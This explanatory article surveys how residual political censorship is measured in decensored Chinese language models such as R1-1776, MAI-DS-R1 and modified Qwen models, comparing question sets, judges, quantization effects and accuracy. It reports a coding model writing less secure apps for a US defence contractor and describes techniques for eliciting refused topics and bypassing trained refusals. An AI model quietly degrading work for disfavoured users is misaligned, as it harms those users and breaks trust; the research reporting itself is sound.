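# How much censorship remains after decensoring Chinese language models: R1-1776 and similar efforts

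## What censorship in Chinese models looks like and how it is counted

R1-1776 is a large language model that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity made it from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a month earlier. R1 rivalled the leading American models at mathematics and code, but it declined to discuss Tiananmen Square and answered questions about Taiwan with the Chinese government's official line. Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and it found no censorship left in its own test. Microsoft, Multiverse Computing, Hirundo, Interpretic AI and various community developers have made similar versions of Chinese models. Estimates of how much censorship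 remains in these models depend heavily on which questions testers ask and what they count as a censored answer.

### Weights and filters

Perplexity could do this because R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its 671 billion trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then change how it answers through further training, called post-training. During post-training, a model typically learns to decline requests for bomb recipes, and it can learn to avoid politics in the same way.

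R1's political restrictions are in its weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *R1dacted* (2025) that the restrictions persist when someone runs the model privately, without a DeepSeek server. Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024) had already described the same behaviour in a local copy of Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, so *R1dacted* was wrong to treat R1 as the first such model.

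A hosted chat service can add its own filters around the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), sent 80 sensitive queries in three language versions to each of five Chinese services, including DeepSeek's, and intercepted the traffic between browser and server. They found blocking at three points: when the user's question arrives, when the service searches the web, and when the answer comes out. In some cases the service withdrew a nearly complete answer and showed an error message.

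Decensoring means altering a model so that it answers political questions its developer trained it to avoid. It can change the weights, but not a filter on somebody else's server. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B locally on 10,030 sensitive prompts, they saw 13 clear refusals, but the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. An error message on a Chinese chat site is therefore poor evidence about the model itself, and decensoring has to be tested on the weights themselves or on a service that adds nothing to them.

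The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it and correct it by measures such as retraining the model.

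A later national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), applies more directly to the model weights. Issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, it took effect in November 2025 and requires that at least 90% of sampled raw output be free of 31 listed risks. Providers should also refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer the rest. A developer who wants to satisfy both rules has some reason to prefer a smooth official answer to a refusal. R1 predates the standard, so the standard can't explain R1's behavior.

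### Four forms of censorship

Censored answers come in roughly four kinds. The first two examples below are from Naseh and colleagues, and the other two are from Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026).

- Refusal: on the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied that it was sorry and could not answer.
- State-aligned answer, which gives the government's position in place of the information: on the background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times".
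- Omission: on internet censorship in China, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".
- False statement: a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

False statements are the hardest to interpret because, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, a model that knows little about Liu Xiaobo might invent a biography even if no one trained it to. One solution is to use questions that the same model sometimes answers correctly, which shows that it has the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* (2026) does this with 90 questions and scores each answer by how many established facts it states and how many it contradicts.

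### From answers to a percentage

A censorship rate comes out of four steps. The tester chooses a set of questions, has the model answer them, labels each answer as censored or not, and divides:

censorship rate = answers labelled censored ÷ all answers labelled

The same calculation on a decensored model gives the residual censorship rate. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so careful testers ask each question several times. Pan and Xu asked most of their models each question in 100 separate conversations.

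Most of the difficulty in counting censorship is in labelling the answers. The simplest method is phrase matching, which searches an answer for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This is adequate for counting refusals. Pan and Xu used six Chinese phrases and a limit of 100 characters, and their results agreed with human and machine labels of non-response more than 90% of the time.

A keyword search for the six phrases misses fluent state-aligned answers, which contain no apology, and counts them as good answers. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, for example, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as such and that citizens should obey the law. That reply contains none of the six phrases. Most of R1's censored answers are like this. Naseh and colleagues classed 97.3% of them as template-like and positive about China, and only 2.7% as explicit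 refusals. Even a perfect refusal counter would therefore flag only about 270 of their 10,030 prompts, although R1 censors all of them.

Ian Webster, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, observed in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that R1 gives canned answers without reasoning first, which later testers call thought suppression. As a shortcut, he counted the answers that had no reasoning. This also catches state-aligned answers, but it depends on a quirk of one model and would miss censorship in a retrained model that reasons at length before reciting the official line.

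The remaining method is judging the content of the answer. Human raters can do this, but slowly. A trained classifier can also do it, and the one in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguished sanitized Chinese text from unsanitized with 91% accuracy. Most testers now use an LLM judge, a second language model with written instructions for labelling. In *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, for instance, the judge's labels include "answer refusal", "reframing key facts", "bending key facts" and "lying".

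LLM judges disagree with one another, and how much they disagree depends on the model they are judging. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) used three LLM judges to sort answers by degree of refusal. Each judge matched the majority label between 78% and 86% of the time on one small model, OLMo 7B, and at least 95% of the time on a small Llama model. The study left out what it calls soft censorship, such as omission and selective framing, which is harder to judge than refusals.

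### The public question sets

Three sets recur in this field, and their makers chose the questions in quite different ways.

Webster built Promptfoo's set of 1,360 CCP-sensitive prompts, about 20 per topic, by writing seed questions and having a model generate more. R1 censored about 85% of them, which is the 1,156 in his title. Some prompts request instructions, such as how to get around media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Naseh and colleagues, who give the set's size as 1,156, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored around 83% of it. A high censorship rate on this set may therefore reflect ordinary caution about harmful requests as much as Chinese politics.

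The DECCP set is much smaller, at about 95 questions. Lin brainstormed topics with two American chatbots and kept the questions that Qwen2-7B reliably refused in English, so that model's English refusal rate is near 100% by construction. When he asked the same questions in Chinese, refusals fell by more than 80%. Counting only refusals would make the model look more open in Chinese, but its answers were no improvement. It called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. When asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found in 2022, it told a story about a different woman in the 1930s.

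Pan and Xu chose their 145 questions independently of any model's behaviour. They drew them from events that Chinese censors removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually. Nearly all the questions take the neutral form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. Thirty are less sensitive and serve as a comparison. In their supplement, Pan and Xu count Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* among these less sensitive topics.

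Of the four Chinese models tested, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, a 2025 DeepSeek model about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models refused more simply because they were weaker.

The other two measures, answer length and accuracy, separate Chinese from non-Chinese models less clearly. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals, but DeepSeek's remaining answers, at around 400 characters, were about as long as GPT-4's, and much of the average gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within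 the non-Chinese range. A tester who counted only DeepSeek's refusals would miss its wrong answers.

Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, though language mattered less than where the model came from. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and cannot prove that regulation caused the difference. Their language result is the opposite of Lin's for Qwen2. R1 shows a third pattern. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 English prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, so a rate measured in one language does not reliably predict the rate in another.

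### One model, two rates: DeepSeek-V3

The 10,030 prompts also supply the best illustration of how far a question set can move a result. Naseh and colleagues took about 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write the rest. They dropped any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. R1's 100% on this set is therefore true by definition. (It isn't far off in general, though. On 2,880 fresh questions spread evenly over 96 topics, R1 censored every question in 66 of the topics.)

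They then gave the prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. Of the 10,030 prompts, V3 gave template-like pro-China answers to 1,296 and refused 48, for a total of 1,344, or 13.4%. Perplexity had tested V3 on its own set of about 1,000 prompts and got a rate of roughly 73%, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

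A 60-point gap is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error at these sample sizes is under one point for the first figure and about three points for the second.

Nor, on its own, can the selection on R1's behaviour. Questions that R1 censors ought to be harder than average for a close relative, so the selection should have pushed V3's rate up. The safety filter doesn't help much either. If Perplexity's set had been full of generally harmful requests, V3 might have refused many of them for ordinary reasons, but GPT-4o censored 0% of that set and o3-mini about 1%. (This is the same o3-mini that, in its high-effort setting, censored 83% of Promptfoo's prompts.)

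The remaining differences are in the content and language of the questions, the definition of censorship and how each team ran the model. The most common subject among the 10,030 prompts is international affairs involving China, but most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre, so a set with more questions like those would show a higher rate of censorship. Perplexity's prompts were multilingual, while the others were in English. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, and a different host or version could behave differently.

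The definition of censorship may matter most. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and template-like praise that failed to answer the question. Perplexity used a broader definition, asking its human and machine judges to look for answers that were evasive or "overly sanitized". A bland account of 1989 that mentions the protests but omits the deaths could count as censored under Perplexity's definition but not under Naseh's. Scoring the same V3 answers under both definitions would show how much of the 60 points this explains.

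## Developers' own tests before and after decensoring

Outsiders cannot run that comparison because Perplexity published the weights of R1-1776 but not the questions it tested them on. The model card doesn't link to those questions, the judge instructions or the training data. By contrast, Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) came with the company's evaluation code and datasets.

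### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity outlined its procedure, and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reprinted the steps. Experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to detect these topics and ran it on users' questions. It kept the questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence, provided the user had agreed to their use in training, and removed any that contained personal information, which left 40,000 prompts.

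According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, all of these prompts had previously drawn censored answers. But in the outline that Neowin reprinted, a prompt only had to trigger the classifier to be included, so the 40,000 may include questions that R1 already answered properly.

The team then paired each prompt with a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. Perplexity reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, and The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose where it got them. This is the most important gap in the account, because the new model learned its claims about topics such as Xinjiang and Taiwan from those 40,000 answers.

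In the last step, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on the new prompts and answers, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software, according to eWeek. eWeek also reports that when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

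### From 85% to zero

Perplexity tested R1-1776 on the same set of more than 1,000 prompts it had used for DeepSeek-V3. It published the scores only as a chart, so the percentages others quote are approximate readings. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* puts the censorship rate at about 85% for R1 and 0% for R1-1776. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 5%, censored slightly more than the two OpenAI models and far less than V3.

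The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but it's less clear how close to zero the true rate is. If a model censors a fraction p of questions of a certain kind, the chance of seeing no censored answers in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so seeing none in 1,000 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

Even this limit assumes that the thousand prompts are independent, which they probably aren't. R1 fully censored 66 topics in Naseh and colleagues' test, which suggests that it tends to censor a topic either entirely or not at all. If Perplexity's prompts cover the same 300 topics as its training data, and R1-1776 is equally consistent within a topic, the test has only about 300 independent observations and the limit rises to about 1%.

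The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. Perplexity trained R1-1776 on a list of censored topics and then tested it on censored topics, and its model card does not mention whether the test prompts were kept out of the training data. A topic that the experts forgot might be missing from both the training data and the test. Training on censored topics may also be why R1-1776 scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no special training for this test.

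### Mathematics and general knowledge

Retraining can damage a model's other abilities, so Perplexity compared the original and retrained models on four public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), DROP (reading comprehension), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and AIME 2024 (a hard American high-school contest). On the first three, their scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point.

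R1-1776 probably scored slightly higher than the original R1 on AIME, with 80.96% against 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the scores the other way round, but DeepSeek's own results table, which Vector Institute's *deepseek r1* reproduces, lists 79.8% for the original R1. This correction assumes that Perplexity used DeepSeek's figure.

It hardly matters which is right, because the gap of 1.16 points is about a third of one problem. The 2024 contest had 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

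### Microsoft's version, and its scores for R1-1776

Microsoft also retrained R1 and tested its model, MAI-DS-R1, alongside the original and R1-1776. The training data included about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics "with reported biases" and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* states that DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, but does not explain how Microsoft got uncensored answers from a censored model.

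The tests covered 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks, and 320 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. Microsoft also scored the answers on blocked topics from 0 to 4 for how well they addressed the question, a measure it called satisfaction.

| Microsoft's test | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics: uncensored answers | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
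| Blocked topics: satisfaction (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests: harmful reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| MMLU | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics, in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics, in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

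Microsoft produced all the R1-1776 scores in this table, and it wanted its own model, MAI-DS-R1, to look better. That makes the first row, where R1-1776 answered 99.1% of the prompts, rather convincing. The difference between the two models in that row is about seven prompts in 3,300, which could easily be due to chance.

The residual rate of 0.9% in the same row, measured on 3,300 prompts, implies a true rate of roughly 0.6% to 1.3%. That is above the 0.3% upper limit that seemed to follow from Perplexity's thousand prompts. The two tests used different prompts, languages and judges, so the results don't contradict each other, and the earlier limit applies only to Perplexity's test.

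Microsoft claims its real advantage is in satisfaction. If the scores are fair, R1-1776 often addressed the subject but didn't answer the question very well. But the metric is internal, and Microsoft published the scores without the prompts or sample answers. Microsoft explains its higher score by saying its answers are "likely" more relevant, but the score measures relevance, so this nearly restates the result.

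R1-1776 gave harmful answers to harmful requests slightly more often than R1. The four-point difference on 320 requests could easily be chance, so it is little evidence that decensoring made the model more dangerous overall. The biggest increase was on requests for misinformation, from 50% to 65%. MAI-DS-R1's rates were much lower, as one would expect after training on 110,000 safety examples, whereas Perplexity was not trying to make R1 safer. The reasoning scores are less reliable than the answer scores because Microsoft logged 67 parsing errors in R1-1776's reasoning, compared with 26 for R1 and none for its own model.

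Microsoft's ability tests mostly support Perplexity's claim that R1-1776 performs on par with R1. All three models got the same score on AIME. But R1-1776 scored more than eight points below R1 on school mathematics in Chinese, though its English score was almost the same, and two to six points below R1 on all five programming tests. Perplexity's four benchmarks were in English and included no programming, so they could not have detected either loss. The Chinese result matters most because R1 censors most heavily in Chinese and a retrained model has the most to relearn in that language. Part of the programming gap, at least on LiveCodeBench, may come from Microsoft's limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which penalises a model that reasons at greater length.

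### The Qwen releases of late 2026

Interpretic AI released a decensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026 and tested it on Pan and Xu's questions, asked in Chinese. Of 113 sensitive questions, the original model censored its answers to 98 (86.7%), and the decensored model censored its answers to 4 (3.5%). These figures come from the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), which summarises Interpretic's model page.

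Interpretic deserves credit for using a question set that other people had designed for another purpose. But with only 113 questions, the residual rate is imprecise. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small counts, gives a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 8.7%. That range accounts for chance in which similar Chinese-language questions were chosen, but not for mistakes by the judge. One wrong label would move the rate by almost a full point, and Interpretic did not name the judging model or report whether a person had checked any of its labels. It described its method only as a "targeted weight edit". It also cautioned that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

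Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for businesses, released its version of Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder the same month. It used a method it calls behavioural unlearning, which is extra training that removes one behaviour from a model and keeps the rest. On CCPC-500, a set of 500 questions that Hirundo wrote itself, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% (20 answers, with an uncertainty range of about 2.6% to 6.1%). *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a larger fall on the same questions for a general-purpose Qwen model, from 89.8% to 2.8%.

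Hirundo claims that removing the political alignment also made the model's code safer. It had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the instructions, and then attacked the finished apps. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. After the modification, this gap was no longer statistically significant, which does not prove that it had disappeared. According to the anoni.net community, the appendix to Hirundo's post reports that one significant gap remained in the modified model, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo ran the full experiment on only one task, chosen from a sample of 11 because it showed the clearest gap. On ten other tasks, the modified model built working apps about as often as the original. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in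 *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, called the research interesting and asked for more details on how Hirundo had removed the bias.

As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of either company's figures. The closest to an independent check came five days later, when the American developer Nous Research released Arete-27B, its own modification of Qwen3.8-27B. Nous tested the same original model that Interpretic had started from, but its test isn't a replication because the modified model and the questions are both different. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that 22% of the original's answers contained propaganda, compared with 0.9% of Arete's.

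The same Qwen model censored 87% of its answers in Interpretic's test and gave propaganda in 22% of its answers in Nous's. Interpretic asked in Chinese about events and people that Chinese censors suppress, while Nous took its 803 prompts from English-language sources on broader subjects, including education and the environment. Nous also counted an answer as propaganda only if the judge could quote a phrase from it that adopted the official line. A refusal contains no such phrase, so it would lower a model's score for facts but not change its propaganda rate.

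Not every attempt on this model succeeds. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, a hobbyist's model card, describes training that raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on 18 questions about China from 10 to only 12. The same training data had produced a perfect 18 on the previous generation. This is a tiny test by one person, but it helps balance the reported successes because companies have little reason to publish their failures.

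### Whether one slant replaced another

Some users on R1-1776's discussion page called the model biased. lzh7522, in *Ethical issue(s)*, argued that Perplexity had collected data only on topics censored in China and had therefore made "another BIASED model towards another political view". FICON-Team, in *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China*, considered the model more hostile to China than ChatGPT, but gave no examples. Perplexity says the new answers are factual and unbiased.

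The objection is stronger for questions of opinion than for questions of fact. A model that starts to say correctly whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 has not taken up a new ideology. But a model asked whether Taiwan ought to be independent can decline to take sides or favor one, and R1-1776 learned how to handle such questions from 40,000 answers that nobody outside Perplexity has been able to read. There was also no impartial R1 underneath the censorship, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes as neither a "detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model.

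Perplexity's judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers, so R1-1776 could score 0% even if it gave confident falsehoods or one-sided polemics. The test therefore can't show whether Perplexity or its critics are right.

To test accuracy, Nous took two to four facts from a dated source for each prompt and had the judge record whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. On a scale from 0 to 5, the score rose from 2.32 for the original Qwen to 2.98 for Arete, a much smaller improvement than the fall in propaganda from 22% to 0.9%. Removing propaganda evidently does not supply the missing facts, since Google's Gemma 4 31B had almost no propaganda and scored only 2.58, while the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had propaganda in 15% of its answers and scored 3.10.

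Slant is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) scores answers from −1 to +1 by how far they lean towards China. The score depends partly on whether an answer describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", a standard that a critic like lzh7522 is unlikely to accept as neutral.

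Matched questions avoid some of this difficulty because the tester only has to check whether a model treats similar requests alike, without deciding what the right answer about China is. Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of requests, one about China and a comparable one about somewhere else, and gave them to small models that decide which requests an AI system should block. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports that one of Perplexity's own models, built on Qwen, scored the China requests 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much they deserved restriction. Hirundo's patches reduced the gap by 46% to 82% across 17 models, so some bias remained. The same method could test the critics' claim about R1-1776, by asking the model matched questions about abuses by China and by other governments and comparing how harshly it answers.

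Nous, by contrast, says it trained Arete to "reinforce Western values" and does not claim neutrality. It argues that developers should make models that reflect their own worldviews. It also published its training data, so critics can check the answers Arete learned from for a new slant.

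## Independent tests of R1-1776

Perplexity found no censorship in R1-1776, and Microsoft found less than 1%. Two outside tests in the first half of 2025 found much more. The developer known as xlr8harder got refusals when writing to the model in Chinese, and the other test found refusals in a smaller R1-1776 model stored at reduced numerical precision.

### Refusals in Chinese

xlr8harder put 50 politically sensitive requests to several models in several languages. One asked for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1-1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese. TechCrunch, which reported the test in March 2025, called the number high but gave no percentage for R1-1776, so the result is hard to compare with the developers' own rates. Still, "many" out of 50 can't be anywhere near zero.

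xlr8harder suspected a generalization failure, meaning that what a model learns in one language doesn't fully carry over to another. R1-1776 might have learned to discuss Tiananmen Square in English and kept its old habit in Chinese. This is plausible, since the original R1 censored more in Chinese than in the other languages Naseh and colleagues tried.

Perplexity's 40,000 training prompts were multilingual, so the explanation can't simply be that it retrained the model only in English. But Perplexity took the prompts from its own users' questions, so the amount of Chinese depended on how many of those users wrote in Chinese. Perplexity hasn't published that figure. If only a few hundred prompts were in Chinese, the training could easily have failed to carry over to Chinese.

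Microsoft's result is harder to reconcile with xlr8harder's. R1-1776 gave about 30 censored answers to Microsoft's 3,300 prompts, which covered 11 languages. If Chinese was one of the 11 and had an equal share of 300 prompts, its censorship rate would be about 10% even if every censored answer was in Chinese. Differences in the requests may explain part of the gap, because a model that answers a question about the Great Firewall might still decline to write an essay attacking it. The two testers may also have run different copies of the model.

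### Searching for refused topics

A fixed list of questions covers only the topics its author thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to get the topics from the model instead. Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, works in a loop, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

The crawler gets the model to name subjects it might avoid. It removes duplicates, then tests each new subject by having the model write six requests for help with it and sending them back to the model as ordinary questions. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the crawler counts the subject as refused and uses it as a starting point for the next round. At the end, a language model groups the refused subjects into clusters.

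The direct check is necessary because a model made to list forbidden topics may invent some. But three refusals in six is a fairly loose standard. If a model refuses 30% of requests on a subject, that subject still has about a one-in-four chance of counting as refused.

Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose publicly available safety training data cover 36 topics. The crawler found 83% of these topics, while directly asking the model what it refuses found 77% with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this model.

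It was far more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on answers from the full R1. Perplexity also decensored this smaller model, producing R1-1776-70B. Rager and colleagues sorted the China-sensitive topics they found into 12 categories.

| Model and method | China-sensitive categories refused, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, asked directly what it refuses | 1 |
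| DeepSeek-R1-70B, crawled | 11 |
| R1-1776-70B in 8-bit form, crawled | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, crawled | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, crawled | 0 |

The zero for Llama suggests that the political refusals came from DeepSeek's training rather than the underlying model. The 8-bit R1-1776-70B refused every category except protests and subversive content. The ten it refused include human rights, the Chinese political system, censorship, and a single category covering Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang.

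The crawler found refusals in 10 of 12 categories. This count doesn't measure how often a user would meet a refusal, so it is not a residual censorship rate of 83%. It also depends on how finely someone divides the topics. A fixed question list is better for comparing models, because each gets the same questions and the result is a share of answers. A crawl is better for finding topics that the list's author forgot, if the model can name them, but like a phrase search, it misses state-aligned answers.

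### The same model in 16 and 8 bits

Perplexity released R1-1776 in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits for each weight. Many people who run large models use quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The 671 billion weights of the full R1-1776 take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. Quantization usually changes a model's answers only a little.

Rager and colleagues took 50 prompts from their crawl of the 8-bit R1-1776-70B and gave them to the unquantized bf16 version. They report "dramatically different responses" in both English and Chinese and describe the bf16 version as robust to censorship. But their table of categories has no column for that version, and they don't report how many of the 50 prompts it refused. Their evidence for the difference is therefore limited to their description and one published pair of answers.

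Both answers in that pair respond to a request to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989. The bf16 model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to explain the protests and the crackdown, then described pro-democracy demonstrations led by students, intellectuals and workers. The 8-bit model left its reasoning section empty and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

The empty reasoning section is the thought suppression typical of DeepSeek's own models. A canned apology with no reasoning before it looks much more like the old training coming back than like general damage from quantization, which would probably muddle R1-1776-70B's answers on many subjects.

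However, thought suppression isn't proof of censorship. In a balanced set of 300 answers from DeepSeek-R1-70B, it appeared in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the answers that showed it were refusals, so about 96 of the 150 other answers also had no reasoning. Some of these were short replies to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that followed the party line. Webster's shortcut of counting answers without reasoning would wrongly flag the short replies as censored.

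Nor does skipping the reasoning do much to cause refusals. When Rager and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1-70B to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused three of them, including a question about types of tea. They also looked for a subtler effect, by measuring how strongly the model favored "Sorry" over "Okay" as the first word of its answer. If d is the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Okay", their measure is:

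S = d without reasoning ÷ d with reasoning = 3.43 ± 1.21

Rager and colleagues take a ratio above 1 to mean that skipping the reasoning makes refusal more likely. This is true only if d was initially positive. On harmless questions "Okay" may well have had the higher score, which would make d negative, and a ratio of 3.43 would then mean that refusal had become less likely. They give only the ratio, so the three refusals in 100 are better evidence.

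Perplexity would very probably have found the censorship in R1-1776-70B without the crawler if it had run its own thousand questions on an 8-bit copy. The subjects the crawler drew out of the 8-bit model included Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the fallen politician Bo Xilai, and anyone listing topics censored in China would include most of these.

### The fault in Perplexity's service

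Perplexity was itself serving an 8-bit copy. Rager and colleagues noticed similar refusals from the company's official API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the API was running a quantized version, which censored substantially more than the version the company had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025, about seven weeks after releasing R1-1776, so for some of that time paying customers were getting a more censored model than the one advertised.

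It's unclear whether the API was running the full model or the 70B one. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) left DeepSeek-R1-70B out of their experiments because that model stated falsehoods on censored topics much less often than the full R1. They suggest this may be because it is built on Llama, which is uncensored. Since the smaller model had less censorship to remove, a test of R1-1776-70B may not show how the full R1-1776 behaves at 8 bits.

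The fault might also explain xlr8harder's result, which TechCrunch reported before the repair. If xlr8harder used Perplexity's API, the refusals in Chinese could have come from the quantized model, which would help explain why Microsoft's figure was much lower. But the service xlr8harder used is not known. Quantization also would not fully explain why the refusals were concentrated in Chinese, since the 8-bit R1-1776-70B refused in English too. Partly restored censorship may show up most in the language where it was strongest, but nobody has tested this.

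In a much larger test through the same API, Naseh and colleagues sent R1-1776 the 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 had censored, and found no censorship. The model gave no canned answers, never refused outright, and never reasoned at length and then declined. This result is consistent with the crawler study if they ran the test after the repair. It is strong evidence that the hosted model answered political questions in English, but it provides no evidence about its answers in Chinese.

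The same team then tested accuracy on a sample of 600 prompts, comparing R1-1776's answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by a workaround. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of the pairs, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 62.5%. With 600 pairs, neither margin is likely to be due to chance.

In one example, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false, because Qin's activism dates from the late 1970s and he signed the charter but didn't write it. Both errors exaggerate his role in famous events. A model that had learned to give forthcoming answers about dissidents might well make such errors, though one example doesn't establish a pattern.

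Naseh and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 which model's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 picked the original R1 in 70% of cases. This is weaker evidence of bias in R1-1776, because o3-mini-high itself censored most of Promptfoo's prompts and may be a rather cautious baseline.

### Why rounding might restore censorship

The leading explanation comes from Anthropic researcher Sam Marks's post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* and the replies to it. Marks guessed that Perplexity's retraining had taught the model a way of not refusing that small numerical errors could break. One reply suggested, more specifically, that if retraining moved each weight by less than the gap between neighboring 8-bit values, rounding could undo it.

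Suppose the 8-bit values are 0.001 apart, and retraining moves a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0203. The bf16 format can record the change, because its values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. But the nearest 8-bit value to 0.0203 is 0.020, the weight's original value, so quantization erases the change. If this happened to enough weights, the quantized model would be censored again.

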